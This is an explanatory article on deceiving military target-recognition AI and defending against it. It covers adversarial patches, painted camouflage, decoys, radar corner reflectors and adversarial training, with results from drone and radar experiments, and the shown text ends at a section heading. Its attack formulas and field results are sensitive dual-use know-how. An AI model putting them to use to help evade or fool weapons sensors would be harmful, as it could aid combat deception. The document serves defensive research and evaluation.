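# Defending military AI against deception: robust training, sensor fusion and red teaming

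## What is being defended, and against what?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data, such as trucks in drone video or ships in a radar image. Most new ATR uses machine learning rather than hand-written rules for what a truck looks like. Engineers train a model on many thousands of labeled pictures until it can correctly label new ones. Similar models help steer drones and ground vehicles. An enemy who expects to face such software has good reason to try to fool it with paint, dummies, or computer-generated printed patterns.

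The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this kind of deception "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In an evasion attack, the model is already in service and the attacker changes only its input. Tampering with the training data, which NIST calls "poisoning", is a different problem with its own remedies.

### From camera to weapon

A small drone searching a road for vehicles records each camera frame as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An object detector turns the grid into a list of candidate boxes, each with a position, a label such as "truck", and scores. In YOLOv3, a popular and openly available detector, one of the scores is objectness, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. Others rate the possible labels. Multiplying objectness by the label's score gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops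 every box below a threshold, merges boxes that overlap on the same object, and passes on the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator sees a box around a truck that scores 0.87 but not around one that scores 0.43, and never learns that the second truck was close to the threshold. Lowering the threshold would bring that truck back, but the software would also mistake some sheds and haystacks for vehicles.

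Different systems use the box differently. Ukraine's Avengers platform scans drone video and points out equipment to people. Its defense ministry said in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and detect a single object in 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* Drones and other unmanned systems along the front produce more than 50,000 streams a month, far more than analysts could watch closely.

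Other systems connect the detector to the weapon. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, says that as of August 2026 an operator usually chooses a target, and machine vision locks onto it for the last stretch of the flight. Russia and Ukraine are also testing drones that choose their own targets. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone of this type flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia that an operator had selected in advance. Its software, which Russian engineers had reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks, was to pick the final target. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, killing three people. When a drone has no radio link, the detector's errors feed directly into the steering, and no analyst can take a second look.

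### Hiding, false targets and mislabeling

A deceiver can make the detector miss an object, report one that does not exist, or mislabel a real one. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) calls these effects object-vanishing, object-fabrication and object-mislabeling.

In 2026 Russian forces began painting military trucks in bold zebra stripes to camouflage them from software, though the stripes, if anything, make a truck more conspicuous to a person. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images used to train the classifier. A hiding patch serves the same purpose with a printed pattern that a computer has optimized against a detector.

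False targets are mostly decoys, built to look real to one or more sensors. Some inflatable ones contain heat sources to imitate a vehicle's infrared signature, as UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* reports. Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya decoy drones carry a Luneburg lens, a reflector that makes a cheap airframe look on radar like an armed Shahed. Two US Army air defense officers, writing in the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, trace how a wooden copy of a Patriot air defense battery works its way through a Russian strike. Drone video goes to analysts, the analysts identify a Patriot, the coordinates go to a strike team, and attack drones destroy some painted wood. Medium quality is enough, the officers argue, because jamming and air defenses leave the Russians with cheap drones and low-resolution video. Russian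 officials claimed to have destroyed as many as ten Patriot systems during 2025, when Ukraine had received seven batteries. (Armies inflate their claims for other reasons too.)

In that account the decoys fooled people, but it is less certain that they fool software equally well. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. But Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, says the effect on automated classifiers is proposed, not observed.

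The standard example of mislabeling is a civilian one. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cites an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, though any person would have read it correctly. In military use, mislabeling matters most for weapons that attack only the categories of objects on a list. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that investigators opened a Russian drone's computing module and found code showing which categories of objects its engineers had trained it to recognize and attack. If such a weapon's software gives a truck a label that is not on the list, the truck is as safe as if the software had not detected it.

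### Why a pattern that fools no person can fool a model

Zebra stripes painted on a truck sometimes keep a model from recognizing it because they replace expected features with unexpected ones. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) explains that models often rely on very specific features to recognize an object. Computed patterns work in a less intuitive way.

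Suppose a model computes its score for "truck" by multiplying each of a million input numbers by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. An attacker shifts every input by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the score. A person would hardly notice, but together the shifts lower the score by 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.01, a thousandth as much. Real networks are more complicated, but close to any given image they behave similarly enough for the same attack to work. This also explains why a model can handle rain and image grain but still fail against a carefully chosen pattern.

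*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training produces such weights because the patterns are useful. Natural images contain faint regularities, invisible to people, that predict the label well but break under small changes. The paper calls them non-robust features. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so a model learns these features along with wheels and windshields.

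The main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers altered images slightly until a model mislabeled them, then relabeled each image with the model's wrong answer. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabeled, with dogs labeled "cat". A new model trained only on this dataset still did well on unaltered images, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about cats. When the researchers instead removed non-robust features from the training images, the resulting models resisted attack better but were less accurate on natural images.

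The account has critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns should count as features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of model weights. If that division holds, a defender should be able to fix a bug by replacing the model, but not a weakness shared by every model trained on similar pictures. The gap between people and machines is also not total. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people who were shown some kinds of adversarial image agreed with the machine's label well above chance.

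### The attacker's problem as a formula

Let x be the image, y the correct answer and f the model. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is; engineers train a model by making it small. The attacker runs the same machinery the other way and looks for the change d that makes it large:

$$\max_{d \in S} \; L\big(f(x+d),\, y\big)$$

Only S, the set of changes the attacker can make, is specific to the military problem. Much laboratory work lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a small amount ε, written ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε. The arithmetic above was an attack of this type. It requires access to the image after the camera has taken it, which a truck crew doesn't have, so the crew can't change the sky in the image by 1%.

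A crew can change one place a lot. In a patch attack, d is zero everywhere except inside a limited region, where the attacker may set the pixels to anything. *DetectorGuard* (2021) represents this region as a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image, and allows the patch to be over the object, close to it or far from it. A patch far from the object can work because a detector also uses the object's surroundings. The patch has to leave enough of the object visible for a person to recognize it. As *ObjectSeeker* (2022) points out, nobody can detect a completely covered object, so missing a truck that is entirely under a tarpaulin is not a failure of machine learning.

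A printed pattern also has to work on a camera that may see it from any height, at an angle, in haze or at dusk. The attacker therefore maximizes the average loss over many simulated views, which generally makes the pattern less effective in any single one.

The formula describes the worst-case attacker rather than the typical one. Painting stripes or building a wooden radar doesn't require solving an optimization problem. NIST recounts a study of 100 adversarial examples that had confused a commercial detector of phishing websites. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without optimizing anything. A defense that holds against the worst-case attack should also hold against cruder tricks within the same set S. But a decoy is a new object rather than a small change to an old one, so it falls outside the sets that most of this research considers.

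### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives a typical one. The attacker wants to lower the objectness score of a vehicle seen from above, knows the detector completely, and can place printed patterns on the vehicle's roof or on the ground around it.

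This is a white-box attack because the attacker has complete knowledge of the system. NIST says the main use of such attacks is to test systems against the worst case, but a real attacker may learn about a system by capturing a weapon. Some of the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials said that the module in one drone that struck the city had no encryption, so experts could read the terrain images and the code. Meduza mentions no attack built from this material. Still, a drone that flies without a radio link has to carry its model on board, so whoever recovers the module may recover the model too.

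An enemy without a captured drone can try a transfer attack, designing the pattern against a substitute model and hoping that it works on the real one. Substitutes are easy to get. The detector in Woo and Lee's tests is a YOLOv3 trained on two data sets well known to researchers, one of everyday photographs and one of cars seen from overhead. An army that builds its detector from the same parts makes it easier for the enemy to test attacks on a similar model. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) applied the method to systems that spot drones by their radio signals, preparing interference on substitute detectors trained on separate data. One explanation for why transfer works is that models trained on similar pictures pick up similar non-robust features, which are cues invisible to people. NIST also describes attacks that send a live model hundreds of test images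 and observe its outputs, which is more practical against an online service than against a drone overhead.

An adaptive attack takes the defense into account. Suppose an army fits its drones with a filter that blanks out small, garish patches. An enemy who learns of the filter will look for a large, muted pattern that passes through it and still fools the detector. The zebra trucks are a cruder example from the field. Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the classifier on pictures of painted trucks. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* reports that Russian trucks have since appeared with swirls. It quotes a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defense technology agency, who described Russian forces as "continuously testing new camouflage" while Ukrainian developers adapt. Researchers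 treat adaptive attacks as the decisive test of a defense, because many published defenses passed weaker tests and then failed against adaptive attacks.

### How to read the numbers

Detector tests usually report average precision. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, commonly if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the proportion of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the proportion of real objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect score is 1. The 70% figure for Avengers is recall, which does not measure false alarms.

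Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the proportion of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, best counted only over objects the model gets right without an attack. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 trucks, but only 36 when they carry a patch. Measured by trucks found, clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 36%, and the attack succeeds on 54 of 90 trucks, or 60%. With a defense added, the detector finds 80 clean trucks and 56 patched ones, so the attack success rate halves to 24 of 80, or 30%. However, the detector now misses ten more of the 100 trucks when the enemy uses no patches, and the attack success rate does not measure that loss.

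A robust accuracy figure applies only to the attack used in the test, and a better attack can push it lower. Some studies also report how far a patch reduces the detector's confidence score instead of how many vehicles the detector misses. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is large, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will still detect the truck.

### Where a defender can act

- Training: include attacked images, with their correct labels, among those the model learns from.
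- Input: find a suspicious patch and remove it before the detector runs.
- Model output: check whether the answer survives when parts of the image are masked, and in some cases prove that no patch of a given size could change it.
- Sensors: compare the camera's picture with heat, radar or other data.
- Operator: flag unfamiliar inputs and hand the decision to a person.
- Fleet: run different models on different drones, or change them often, so that one pattern does not fool them all.
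- Testing: have a friendly team attack the system before the enemy does.

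## Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

Most evidence about adversarial patches comes from edited image files. Researchers compute a pattern, paste it into photographs of vehicles and count how often the detector fails. An army would have to print the pattern, attach it to a truck and rely on it working through an enemy's camera. Far fewer researchers have tested printed patches, and their results range from large drops in the detector's score to no effect in any frame.

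### What a pattern loses between computer and camera

Printers can't reproduce every color that a screen can show. To measure the loss, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colors and scanned it. On average, the scanned colors were about 46% less vivid than specified. Limiting patches to printable colors had no consistent effect on how well they worked in simulation. The researchers designed some patches using only printable colors and others using a standard set of screen colors, then pasted both kinds into simulated aerial images. The printable patches did better against three of the eleven models tested and worse against three, with no clear difference for the other five.

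Distance weakens the attack more. The simulated decal was 2 meters wide, with 256 cells on each side. At the distance it was designed for, each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm, so the decal was only about 36 pixels wide. Each pixel averaged a block of roughly seven by seven cells, and the model received no finer detail. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal succeeded against one model that labels every pixel in an image 69% of the time from 19 to 30 meters up, but only 4% of the time from 50 to 63 meters. As the camera tilted, success fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day made less difference, with success rates between 11% and 17%. An attack drone gets close to its target, which helps the decal work, but a drone that approaches at low altitude has little view of the roof.

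A pattern can also depend on appearing at the right size, and a truck crew can't control how large its roof looks to a passing drone. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) shrank a working digital patch to 89.5% of its original size, and the attack failed.

The crew also cannot change the pattern from one frame to the next. Shrestha and colleagues designed patches for 24 individual images and found that, on average, each made the model lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the patch covered. When they designed one patch to work on many vehicles and views, that figure fell to 6.5%, and with the limits of printing added it fell to 3%. A picture in which a patch hides everything around it from the model may therefore show a pattern that works only on that picture.

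A camera's software adjusts color and sharpness before the detector receives the image, and Woo and Lee cite earlier work in which differences between cameras strongly affected how well a patch worked. Motion blur, glare and dust also change how the pattern appears. The simulated camera in the decal study did not move, so the study's success rates do not account for motion blur.

### Printed sheets on real cars

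Woo and Lee compared three ways to hide a car from an overhead detector: a sheet on the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 meters; three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 meters long; and only two strips, one on either side. In edited images, the three strips lowered the detector's objectness score the most, by 85.51% on average, compared with 72.59% for the roof sheet and 67.43% for the two side strips.

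A random pattern on the roof produced part of that effect. It lowered the score by 29% and cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%. The computed pattern cut average precision to 6%, so nearly three-quarters of that loss came from covering the roof with any busy pattern.

The choice of measure affects another of their conclusions. Woo and Lee simulated rain, fog and snow while designing some of the patches, and concluded that this didn't help because those patches lowered the objectness score less. But in the same tests without added weather, the weather-trained patches reduced average precision more for all three placements. For the roof sheet, average precision fell to 4% instead of 6%. An enemy who wants the detector to miss trucks might reasonably prefer the weather-trained patches.

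When the patterns were printed, the roof sheet worked better than the strips. The measure is the average score with the pattern divided by the average score without it, so a lower ratio is better for the attacker. On a side street, the roof sheet produced ratios of 0.197 to 0.343, while the strips produced 0.429 for one car and 0.748 for another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by disturbing the car's surroundings, such as road texture and shadows, and that this requires precise alignment. On a real street, the strips can lie slightly out of place or partly out of view, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two measurements of printed strips, and there are no results for a printed version with two side strips.

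All eleven printed measurements also match those in an earlier paper, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, which Woo and Lee credit in the caption to their table. The two papers therefore count as one field test. Du and colleagues filmed the side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters. They used three cars. Driving made the roof sheet somewhat less effective on the gray car, where the ratio rose from 0.251 in sunlight to 0.343, but made almost no difference on the white one.

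The drone results varied much more, with ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 for the three cars. If each car had scored 0.9 without a patch, its score would have dropped to about 0.19, 0.46 and 0.67. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the first two cars but found the third.

The conditions favored the attacker, because Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector and designed the patterns using photographs of the same street and car park where they later tested them. They didn't print any random patterns for comparison. In edited images of the car park, a random pattern on the roof cut the score by 51%, about as much as the printed pattern did on the gray car and more than it did on the white one. The test shows that a printed sheet can hide a car from a detector at these heights, but not how much the computed design contributed.

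### Failures in the desert and on model trucks

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran a harder test. They attached printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and had a drone follow it around a property in the California desert, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 meters). The largest patches were 4 feet square. The team recorded 22 video sequences and tried four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

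The patches had worked well in digital tests, where one cut a detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02. A patch also worked when the team pasted it digitally into the desert footage. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets also produced many false detections, so printing alone had not ruined the patterns.

The team suspected that the patches failed mainly because of their size. They had designed some patches on satellite images in which each pixel covered 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to a square 48 meters across. They then printed it 1.2 meters wide, about 40 times smaller. Only one patch had been trained at varying sizes, and it did no better. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even a team with far greater resources would struggle to make patches that work in a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture. Their test is good evidence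 that a pattern designed without much regard for scale will fail, but weaker evidence about an enemy who plans for the drone's height, as Du and colleagues did. Planning for size can make a large difference. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a clothing pattern's success rate in edited images fell from 93% to 59% when they left out training at several sizes.

Shrestha and colleagues did plan for height and printing, but they tested their printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each model with and without the decal, for 24 pairs in all. A small vehicle photographed from nearby fills as much of the picture as a full-size one from high up, so they could convert each distance into an equivalent altitude. In all 21 pairs that fell within the range of their simulation, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal.

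The decal could have a true success rate above zero and still fail in all 21 attempts. If it worked with probability p each time, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²¹. That chance drops to 5% when p reaches 0.133, so the paper gives 13.3% as its upper bound. The simulation had predicted 12.1% for views from nearly overhead, which is below the bound. The photographs are therefore consistent both with a decal that fails in the physical world and with one that works as often as predicted.

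The bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and photographs from the same position tend to give the same result. Counting seven attempts instead of 21 would raise the bound to about 35%. The only success came in one of the three excluded pairs, at a distance equivalent to less than 19 meters. Shrestha and colleagues say the bound should not be cited for full-size vehicles outdoors.

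Their simulation offers stronger evidence about how much the computed design itself matters. They compared each computed decal with an ordinary printed design of the same size. Against four object detectors, the computed decals succeeded 3% to 7% of the time and the ordinary ones 1% to 5%. Depending on the detector, between about a third and nine-tenths of the computed decals' apparent success came from having a decal of any design on the vehicle.

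### Radar attacks exist only in simulation

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and it works at night and through smoke. People find these pictures hard to read, so users are likely to depend on ATR to interpret them. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAIPAS* that this makes SAR attractive to a deceiver, who has less need to make a trick look natural.

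Ink does little to a radar echo, so proposed attacks on radar usually use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles that send a strong echo back toward the radar. Lemeire and colleagues searched for positions and angles at which a few reflectors, on or near a vehicle, would make a model mislabel it. Earlier designs assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction, and one allowed reflectors in the vehicle's radar shadow, where there is no signal to reflect. The new method looks for an arrangement that works from many directions. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the model, it fooled AConvNet, a network built for radar images, 69.1% of the time.

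That figure comes from simulated reflectors. The researchers took real radar images of military vehicles from a US collection made in the 1990s, calculated the echo each reflector would produce, and added it to the image. This method leaves out waves that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle. Papers in this field often call such attacks "physical" because they use objects that someone could build, but Lemeire and colleagues state that no one has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system.

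Two 2026 papers from Fudan University in Shanghai do not show that their attacks work outside the laboratory. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) fooled eight radar models 79% of the time on average by slightly warping the image, but they concede that doing this to a real radar "remains challenging". In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a radar patch to resemble what an electronic jammer could produce, and they see strong potential for building it in the future.

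### Overstated or untested?

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated", partly because their own patches failed. They also argue that an attack matters only if the enemy has no easier way to get the same result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. Armies already have cheap camouflage and decoys, and a computed pattern would have to outperform them to be worth using.

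DARPA draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. Its *SABER*, the web page of a program to build a military AI red team, says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It adds that researchers usually test them under much more controlled conditions than on a battlefield, and that the US military has only a limited ability to check its deployed systems for such weaknesses. DARPA therefore calls the risk largely unknown.

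DARPA's reading fits the evidence better. The desert patches were badly matched in scale, 21 pairs of photographs of toy trucks can't rule out a success rate of one in ten, and Du and colleagues substantially lowered a detector's score with printed paper. The sceptics still have a strong point, because none of the three field tests showed a computed pattern outperforming an ordinary sheet of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about a hundred usable pairs of photographs from a fixed position would be enough to detect a success rate of 12%. Repeating the toy-truck test on that scale with a full-size truck outdoors, and with a random pattern for comparison, would address the main weakness of both sides' evidence. We would still learn little about military detectors, since these tests all used openly available ones.

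It remains unclear whether any army has used a computed pattern in combat. Reports of Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes and swirls don't establish that anyone optimized the paint against a detector. Wooden Patriots and inflatable vehicles are ordinary decoys, so they aren't evidence either way about computed patterns. An army with a working pattern would have good reason to keep it secret, and a photograph of a painted truck might not settle the question, because it is hard to tell by eye whether a person or a program chose the design.

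## How much does adversarial training help, and what does it cost?

Developers can retrain a detector on pictures of zebra-striped trucks only after such trucks appear at the front, but they can use adversarial training before the enemy tries any deception. They attack their own model during training, give each attacked image its correct label, and train the model on these images. Each update makes the model more resistant to the attacks they have already computed, so they keep computing new ones.

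### One round of training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search for the most damaging change d in the allowed set S inside the developer's own task:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d \in S} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and 𝔼 is the average over the training images and their labels. The inner part is the attacker's search, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even under the worst change the attacker finds. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centers on this formula.

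Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used it to train networks on radar images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range, in ten steps of 2/255. A round of training goes like this:

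1. Run the image through the model and compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
2. Move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, bring it back to that limit. (This is the "projection".)
4. Repeat until the image has gone through ten steps.
5. Update the model's weights to lower its loss on the attacked image, and go on to the next images.

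In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. A pixel that moves the same way every time reaches its limit after four steps. The other six still matter, because the best direction for one pixel depends on how the others have changed.

How well adversarial training works depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues tested their attack, PGD, by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they concluded that a model that withstands PGD should also withstand other attacks that follow the gradient. This is good experimental evidence, but it doesn't prove that no more damaging change to the image exists.

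Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore states that a round with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eleven times as much for ten steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, took about four days on one graphics processor. The paper's method uses the same gradient computation to update both the weights and the attack, which removes nearly all of the extra computation.

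Another shortcut is to attack in a single large step. This can lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its resistance to attacks with more steps. *SORA* (2026) notes that several remedies need so much tuning for each model and data set that they defeat the purpose of saving computation. The extra computation is needed only once, during training on the ground, and a drone runs the finished network as fast as a normally trained one of the same size.

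### Results on radar images

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested three networks on two collections of radar images. The first, MSTAR, is a US collection from the 1990s. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) lists its ten types of ground vehicle, which include tanks, armored personnel carriers, a rocket launcher and a bulldozer. The team trained the networks on 2,747 MSTAR images and tested them on 2,425 others. For ships, the team used five classes from FUSAR-Ship, with 500 training images and 4,006 test images. The test attack had the same limit of 8/255 as the training attack but took 20 steps and used full knowledge of the network.

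| Network | Vehicles, clean accuracy | Vehicles, robust accuracy | Ships, clean accuracy | Ships, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57% | 75.71% | 54.52% | 42.36% |
| AlexNet | 92.29% | 75.42% | 44.96% | 39.04% |
| Two-Stream | 94.76% | 83.79% | 52.05% | 41.81% |

Out of 1,000 vehicles, Attn-CNN would label about 976 correctly without an attack and 757 if the enemy attacked every image. Two-Stream would label about 948 and 838 correctly, which is 28 fewer without an attack and 81 more with one. If all errors are equally bad, Two-Stream is the better choice once the enemy attacks more than about a quarter of the images.

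The ship results are poor even without an attack, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute to some classes having far more images than others. AlexNet's accuracy on ships falls by only six percentage points under attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the model was already wrong more than half the time.

Other studies of MSTAR give a rough idea of how these networks would have done without adversarial training. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended network with a clean accuracy of 90%. PGD with a limit of 0.002 cut its accuracy to 7%, and a limit of 0.005 cut it to zero. Assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, the larger limit is less than a sixth of 8/255. By comparison, 757 correct labels out of 1,000 is a great improvement, though the 2026 study attacked a different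 network and tested it on only 500 images.

In a second, less bleak baseline, from *FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), an undefended network's accuracy fell from 99.6% on clean images to 44.5% on attacked ones. The attacks were a mixture of PGD and simulated reflectors on the vehicle, so the 44.5% is not the network's accuracy against PGD alone.

Zhang and colleagues, whose image-warping attack on radar models came up earlier, compared the same type of network, ResNet, with and without adversarial training. Of the vehicles that the network labeled correctly before the attack, PGD made it mislabel 79% without the defense and 48% with it.

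All these results may overstate how well the networks perform. The radar's downward viewing angle differs by only two degrees between the standard MSTAR training and test images, and each image contains a single vehicle. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) calls the field "exceedingly dependent on the MSTAR dataset". Wickramasinghe and colleagues' attack also changed every pixel, so the robust accuracy in the table does not predict how well the networks would classify trucks fitted with metal reflectors.

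### Attacks that were not in the training

The model learns to resist changes in the set S that its developers chose, but a change outside S may still work. Zhang and colleagues tried nine attacks on their adversarially trained network. Eight, including PGD, succeeded between 44% and 50% of the time. The ninth, their own warping attack, succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 82% without the defense, so the training helped somewhat even against this attack.

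The same problem is more serious for patches. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find people who carry a printed patch or wear clothes covered in a computed pattern. On the data set used for the patch attack, the patch cut an undefended detector's average precision from 96% to 37%. On a second data set, the two kinds of patterned clothing cut it to less than 1%. In each test, the attacker knew the defense.

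In this experiment, training on patches did not protect against patches. A detector trained on square patches alone scored 35% against the patch, slightly worse than with no defense, and under 2% against the clothing. Using larger training patches did not solve the problem, and the largest gave worse results against all three attacks than a patch half that size. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys so much of the object that the model has too little left to learn from.

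Combining two kinds of attack during training gave much better results. One changed the whole image faintly, by at most 4/255 per pixel, and the other added strong changes in small squares on each object, where the gradient was largest. The resulting detector scored 78% against the patch and 60% and 56% against the two kinds of clothing. Its average precision on clean images fell by less than one point on the first data set and rose by six points on the second.

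The benefit was uneven across detectors. DN-DETR, a different detector trained in the same way, scored 57% against one kind of clothing but only 17% against the other. Paint that covers a whole truck is closer to patterned clothing than to a sheet on the roof, so training only on roof sheets would probably give little protection against paint.

### Training with 780 pictures

Li and colleagues had 118,287 labeled photographs to train on, but a team preparing a detector for one stretch of road may have only a few hundred. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ARMOR*, using 780 frames of the side-street footage from Du and colleagues' test for training and 63 for testing. (Wickramasinghe and colleagues' method, also called ARMOR, is unrelated.) The detector was a YOLOv3 already trained to find cars in other overhead images.

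Wang and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training was "highly unstable" on this data and did badly in every setting, but they give no figures, so it is hard to tell how much it would have improved with better tuning. They attribute the instability to the attack and the model changing together during training, which makes it difficult to settle on good weights, and say that a shortage of data makes this worse.

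Their replacement alters the training images without searching for the most damaging change. It blacks out everything outside the boxes that people have already drawn around the cars, so the model has to learn from the cars and not the road around them. It also uses the boxes to place a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car, which teaches the model to recognize a car even when there is something odd on its roof.

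Training starts with ordinary images, continues with the blackened ones, and ends with a mixture of both. The last phase is necessary because anything visible in a blackened image is probably a car, so the model learns to report cars too readily. A detector that stopped training before this phase reported many cars that weren't there, and its average precision on clean images was 0.64. The final phase brought it back to 1.00.

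Wang and colleagues then computed a roof patch with full knowledge of the defended model. The patch cut the detector's average confidence in the cars from 0.92 to 0.62, while detectors with other defenses ended between 0.14 and 0.30. Most of the gain came from the black backgrounds. Training with random patches alone raised confidence under attack from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the phase with black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. In a second test, with footage from a drone moving over a car park, the defended detector kept a confidence of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for one trained only on ordinary pictures of the site.

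The defence looks less impressive in the side-street test when measured by average precision. Under attack, this was 0.97 for the defended detector and 0.95 for one trained on ordinary pictures with simulated weather. Average precision depends on whether cars score higher than everything else in the picture, not on how high they score. The patch pushed the second detector's scores for the cars far below the usual threshold of 0.5, but most of the cars still ranked above the background. On this street, a defender could have found most of them by lowering the threshold. Elsewhere, a lower threshold could cause more false alarms, and the defender would have to know how far to lower it.

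The team also tried five variations of its attack, each with one change. The most effective started the search from a random pattern instead of the patch that had fooled the undefended model. It cut average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold, so the detector would miss many of those cars. An attacker who combined several of the improvements might do better.

The defense did well in a test with a printed patch, but the patch was designed against the undefended detector. The researchers fixed it to the roof of a car. Confidence was 0.01 for the undefended detector, 0.38 for one trained on ordinary pictures of the street and 0.75 for the defended one. An enemy who captured the defended model would make a stronger patch designed to beat it, and the researchers did not print one of those.

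They also filmed moving palm-sized toy cars to test the effect of blur. With a patch, the defended detector again did best, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.23 for ordinary training. But it scored only 0.65 without a patch, while the ordinarily trained detector scored 0.95. Wang and colleagues suspect that blur changes the car features that their method teaches the detector to rely on. All these tests used civilian cars or models of them, and a moving army truck covered in mud may look even less like the training pictures.

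### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

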